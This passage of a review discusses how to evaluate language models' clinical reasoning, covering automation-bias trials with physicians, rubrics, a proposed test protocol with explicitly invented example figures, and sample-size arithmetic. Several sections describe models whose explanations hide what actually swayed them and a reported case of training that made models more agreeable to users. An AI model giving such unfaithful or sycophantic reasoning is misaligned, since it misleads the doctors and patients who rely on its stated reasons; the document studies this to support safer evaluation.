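Pres and colleagues favour training models for consistency by penalising conflicting answers to related questions. For two versions of a case that differ only in the user's opinion, the penalty is 0 if the model's decisions agree and −1 if they don't, regardless of its explanations. This penalty needs to be combined with a reward for correct answers, because a model that gives the same wrong diagnosis to both versions receives no penalty. A complete ban on changing the answer would also stop the model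 from learning from a reliable colleague. Pres and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which consistency training made models more inclined to agree with users, the opposite of what it was meant to do.

### Why less bias doesn't mean more faithful reasoning

A remedy can change how often a cue sways the model's answer, how often the model admits that the cue influenced it, or both. Suppose a model switches to a suggested diagnosis in 40 of 100 cases and mentions the suggestion in 20 of those 40. The figures below show two possible results of further training.

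| | Switches | Mentioned | Unmentioned | Acknowledgement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Less biased model | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0% |
| More open model | 40 | 38 | 2 | 95% |

The less biased model switches answers far less often but never gives the reason when it does. The more open model is as easily swayed as before, but its traces nearly always include a warning. Which model is safer depends on whether a doctor reads the trace and acts on the warning, because the more open model still gives 40 swayed answers.

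A model may give unfaithful reasons even if no suggestion can change its answers. For example, it might diagnose an embolism based only on a patient's long flight but cite the patient's swollen calf as the reason. A paired test that compares its answers with and without a colleague's opinion would miss this, because the answer would stay the same.

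## Building a clinical evaluation from these tests

A clinical evaluation has to include people reading the model's output, because tests on the model alone don't show what happens when someone reads it. An answer swayed by a cognitive bias does less harm if the doctor rejects it, and a misleading explanation matters most when it persuades someone.

### Which differences patients and physicians notice

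In their fourth experiment, Afolabi and colleagues had three models each answer 30 patient questions from a medical forum on Reddit. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written each one.

| Mean rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
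| Physicians: logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Laypeople: actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

Laypeople noticed that ChatGPT gave clearer steps to follow, rating it 0.71 higher than the other model for actionability, but they rated it only 0.15 higher for trust. Physicians' accuracy ratings differed by 0.54. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that laypeople found the models comparably good while physicians saw clear differences, but for laypeople this is true of trust and not of actionability.

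Lay trust in individual answers also correlated poorly with their accuracy for Claude (0.12) and ChatGPT (0.03), though better for Gemini (0.47). Trust correlated with the physicians' ratings of logical consistency for ChatGPT (0.50) and Gemini (0.45), as we would expect if people trust answers that seem consistent. These correlations are tentative. Afolabi and colleagues calculated 45 of them, each from 30 answers, and the raters in each group agreed only moderately. Eight correlations were significant, when about two would be by chance.

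The prompt asked for concise answers, and the researchers capped Claude's at 300 tokens, which may have lowered its completeness score. The raters saw no reasoning traces, so the experiment doesn't show whether a trace would have made them more trusting. They also didn't have to act on the advice.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation too readily. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and judging its output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

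Physicians given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

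The trial had no group without advice, so some of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that did include an unaided baseline. Wrong recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below that baseline, and correct ones reportedly made an accurate decision ten times as probable. That figure must refer to odds unless fewer than 10% of the unaided decisions were right.

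Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, 27 radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest.

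In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects when people committed to an answer before reading the model's analysis. Their 162 participants, who reported some medical training, gave 939 responses to US licensing exam questions. They abandoned a correct answer in 10.3% of cases when the model was wrong and in 5.6% when it was right. The difference is a rough estimate of the harm from the model's mistakes, although people may also waver more on questions that models often get wrong. The participants' initial accuracy was only 45.7%, so practising doctors might respond differently.

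### Whether explanations help doctors reject mistakes

Explanations could help doctors catch a model's mistakes, or could make those mistakes more convincing. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats, or with no advice. The researchers left GPT-4's own mistakes in the advice. The last column covers advice in which both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong.

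| Format of the advice | Gain in accuracy over no advice | Followed a correct diagnosis with a correct explanation | Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 5.0 points (not significant) | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short justifications | 2.5 points (not significant) | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 90.8% | 30.4% |

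Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Step-by-step reasoning did much better than the ranked list, but radiologists followed wrong advice just as often with the reasoning as with the bare diagnosis. Part of the advantage over the bare diagnosis may come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 15 when it didn't. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct, but the advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

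The 80.0% for the ranked list also needs caution. GPT-4's top diagnosis in that format was wrong in only seven cases, and the figure covers only those where the explanation was also wrong. One or two tempting mistakes could account for much of the figure.

None of these studies compared faithful explanations with unfaithful ones. In the radiology trial, every wrong diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning came with a wrong explanation, so radiologists had a chance of noticing the bad argument. Clinicians are less likely to notice a problem when a triage note has changed the model's answer but the explanation cites plausible medical reasons instead of the note.

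*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most of the randomised evidence also comes from written cases. A doctor in a live consultation can examine the patient's calf, but has less time to check the model's argument.

### Judging the clinician and the model together

In their *BMJ Quality and Safety* editorial, Rodman and Zwaan argue that researchers should evaluate the clinician and the model as a pair. Measures such as sensitivity suit a fixed classifier, but a language model's output varies with chance and context. Exams treat the model as a trainee preparing to work alone, which isn't its present role. Doctors benefit from second opinions even though the colleagues who give them are sometimes wrong. On this view, a particular bias in a model is weak evidence about whether the model helps a clinician. A difference between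 how the two reason could even be useful, for example if the model starts from how common a disease is in the population and the doctor adjusts for the local clinic.

A clinical evaluation needs to test physicians and the model together, because the model's own score can be a poor guide to how much it helps them. In the trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, access to a model didn't significantly improve diagnostic reasoning among 50 physicians. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% for physicians with access and 74% for those without, while the model alone scored 16 points above the physicians without access.

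Testing only doctors and the model together would leave gaps, however. A trial with six cases per doctor can't cover every misleading note or referral, and an average gain can hide a rare, serious failure. Such a trial also doesn't show whether a doctor went wrong because the model was biased, lacked knowledge or gave a misleading explanation. Tests of the model alone can cover thousands of cases cheaply and find the ones worth testing with doctors.

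### What existing rubrics score

A hospital might hope to avoid these experiments by grading the model's written reasoning with a rubric, a list of criteria that reviewers apply to a text. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, a preprint revised in October 2026, reviews the available instruments and sorts what they measure into six qualities:

- Problem representation is how well a summary captures the patient's problem. R-IDEA, a tool for grading doctors' admission notes, scores it.
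- For differential diagnosis and management, HealthBench scores answers against criteria written by physicians, with negative weights for harmful content.
- TIMER-Eval tests whether a model keeps events in a patient's record in the right order. It doesn't test whether the model knows that a later entry can replace an earlier one.
- For counterfactual reasoning, MamaBench uses 217 pairs of maternal and child-health cases in which one finding changes the correct diagnosis.
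- Tests of calibrated uncertainty include a benchmark that checks whether a "possible" finding stays "possible". Models preserved the original level of certainty in fewer than half of cases.
- For faithfulness, the review lists only Afolabi and colleagues' redaction experiment.

The last entry omits Bolla and colleagues and Matton and colleagues, who also removed information from MedQA questions. One person screened the sources and didn't keep a full search log, so such gaps aren't surprising.

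The review still makes a strong case that no rubric can score faithfulness from the text alone. A checklist can confirm that an argument mentions the swollen calf, but not that the calf affected the answer. Tools for grading doctors avoid this problem only because their users assume that a doctor's note describes the doctor's thinking. Testing that assumption for a model requires changing the case or the trace and observing the answer. The review therefore recommends a separate experiment alongside the rubric, and warns that a changed answer does not by itself prove the original explanation faithful.

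The review also gives a reason to weight criteria by harm. In a study by Ismail and colleagues, models met 80% to 90% of simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32.4% to 41.7% of those essential to safety. An average over all criteria would hide this gap, so the review proposes capping the score whenever an answer misses a critical item.

### A combined protocol

None of the studies above combines all these tests. The protocol below is a proposal assembled from them, and nobody has validated it as a whole.

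1. Fix the model version and the decision. Record the prompt, the reasoning effort and exactly what the clinician will see. Choose a decision with consequences, such as whether to order a scan, and agree in advance which errors are serious and which results would count as failure.
2. Write paired cases and have clinicians check that the facts match. Some clinicians should also diagnose each version without seeing the other. Add pairs in which a decisive fact really does change, and include correct suggestions as well as wrong ones.
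3. Run every version repeatedly to measure repeat-run disagreement.
4. Run the cue, order and wording tests, changing one thing at a time.
5. For cases in which the decision switches, check whether the stated reasoning mentions the cue, then remove the cited findings singly and together.
6. Have two clinicians code a sample of traces, with the final answer and the version of the case hidden from them.
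7. Report serious errors separately from accuracy.
8. Give a selection of cases to clinicians, some with the model's output and some without.

The fifth step can mislead if researchers use the same runs to select cases and to measure them. Some cases will have switched by chance, so they need new runs of both versions. The removal tests should also cover a random sample of cases that didn't switch, because a model can cite irrelevant reasons for a stable answer.

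The changed facts in the second step protect against rewarding a model that never changes its advice, and the correct suggestions protect against rewarding one that has learned to reject every suggestion.

In the last step, the selection should include both correct and wrong advice, and one group should work unaided. The cases should be simulated, since nobody should deliberately give wrong advice about real patients. This step can also test ways of presenting the output. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, for example, describes a randomised trial of a prompt to scrutinise advice more carefully. The participants were 72 physicians trained in AI.

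### The protocol applied to the constructed case

In the constructed case, the decision is whether to recommend a scan for pulmonary embolism. The plain version leaves out the triage note. All figures are invented, with 20 runs per version unless the table gives another number.

| Test | Version of the case | Runs recommending a scan | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat runs | Plain version, two batches | 20 and 19 | There is little noise. |
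| Cue | Triage note at the start | 8 | The note changes the decision. |
| Order | Triage note at the end | 17 | Most of the effect depends on reading the note first, which suggests anchoring. |
| Wording | Note at the start, same findings in the patient's own words | 7 | The wording has no clear further effect, but 20 runs could miss a moderate one. |
| Changed facts | No note, no flight, normal calves, pain only when pressing on a bruised rib | 1 | The model doesn't recommend a scan for everyone. |
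| Acknowledgement | The 12 runs with the note at the start that advise against a scan | None, by selection | The explanation mentions the note in 2 of the 12, so a doctor would usually not learn of its influence. |
| Removal | Plain version without the calf | 19 | The calf wasn't needed, though the other findings may have been enough. |
| Removal | Plain version without the flight | 6 | The model relies heavily on the flight. |

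The last two rows show a problem unrelated to the triage note. Without the flight, the patient still has a swollen calf, breathlessness and pleuritic pain, so a sound model should still recommend a scan. If the tested model's explanations had presented the calf as the main reason, they would have misled the reader about what decided the advice.

The clinicians who code the traces can then check whether these faults are visible. If they label anchoring in most of the 12 traces that advise against a scan and in few of the others, a doctor reading the trace has some chance of catching the mistake. If they find reasonable arguments in all 12, the doctor probably has no such chance.

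For the harm report, the 12 runs count as serious errors because a patient with a clot in the lung might go home without a scan. A wrong diagnosis that still led to a scan would count as inaccurate but less harmful.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a model switches its decision in 100 cases and acknowledges the cue every time. The true rate of unacknowledged switches could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper 95% limit:

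p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 switched cases, p is 0.0295, so a true rate of about 3% remains possible. Dividing 3 by the number of cases approximates this limit. To bring it down to 1%, a researcher needs about 300 switched cases with no omissions.

Only cases where the model switches its answer count towards this limit, so a model that resists cues is harder to assess. The table gives the upper limits when there are no unacknowledged switches.

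| Cases with a cue | Switched cases | Limit as a share of switches | Limit as a share of all cases with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 500 | 10 | 26% | 0.6% |
| 1,500 | 300 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

With only ten switches, we know little about how openly the model reports influences. But we can be as sure as we would be with 100 switches that hidden influences are rare among all the cases, which probably matters more to a hospital.

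Repeated runs of one case provide less information than the same number of separate cases. If 100 switched runs come from ten cases, and runs of the same case have a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 18 independent cases. The limit then rises from 3% to about 15%. Once there are enough runs to measure the noise, adding new cases is usually more useful than adding runs.

By the same arithmetic, a model that makes no serious errors in 300 cases could still have a serious error rate of 1%. That would mean 100 serious errors a year in a hospital that used it for 10,000 such patients annually. Comparisons between groups of clinicians are even less precise. Even with 101 radiologists, Spitzer and colleagues' estimate of the gain from step-by-step advice ranged from 5.3 to 19.2 points.

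These limits also assume that the test cases resemble the hospital's patients and that the detector correctly recognises acknowledgements. Detectors can disagree widely, so people should label a sample of the explanations by hand.

### What a pass would allow a hospital to claim

Passing these tests supports only a narrow claim. For example, a hospital could say that misleading triage notes changed this version's advice on scans in fewer than 2% of cases like those tested, and that its explanations mentioned the note in most of the rest. If the study with clinicians also went well, the hospital could add that doctors made better decisions with the model than without it, within the precision of that study. These results might justify a monitored trial for the same decision.

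A good result on these tests would not justify using the model for other decisions or assuming that it resists untested cues. It also would not show that the model's reasoning is faithful in general, because the tests can detect only the influences that someone thought to add or remove.

Passing these tests also doesn't show that a doctor will catch the model's remaining errors. The US agency AHRQ warns that people don't always review AI output effectively and consistently. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) argues that relying on clinicians as a failsafe shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. A doctor who overrides a cancer warning has to justify the decision and is open to blame if the warning was right, so doctors have a reason to go along with the model.

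*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that models alone can outperform doctors who use them on complex reasoning tasks, though it notes that such tasks cover only part of clinical practice. A hospital can't settle that dispute by measuring accuracy alone. Doctors who reject much of a model's good advice may do worse on average than the model alone, yet still prevent its most serious mistakes. The results therefore need to show both where doctors rejected good advice and where they caught the model's mistakes.

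The results no longer apply once the model changes, because an update can alter how it responds to a cue without changing its exam score. Afolabi and colleagues list such drift among the safety risks of medical models. A new prompt may also affect the results. GPT-5.4's flip rate differed widely between the two MedMisBench evaluations, which used different instructions, although they also shared only some of their questions.

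A change in the display can matter even if every answer stays the same. In Young's experiment, mentions of the hint were much less common in final answers than in traces. If a hospital passed a model with its full trace visible and the provider later switched to summaries, the hospital would have to repeat the acknowledgement check and the study with clinicians. It could keep the results on cues, order and wording if the provider confirmed that the model itself was unchanged. After a model update, the hospital would have to rerun everything except the clinicians' checks of the cases.
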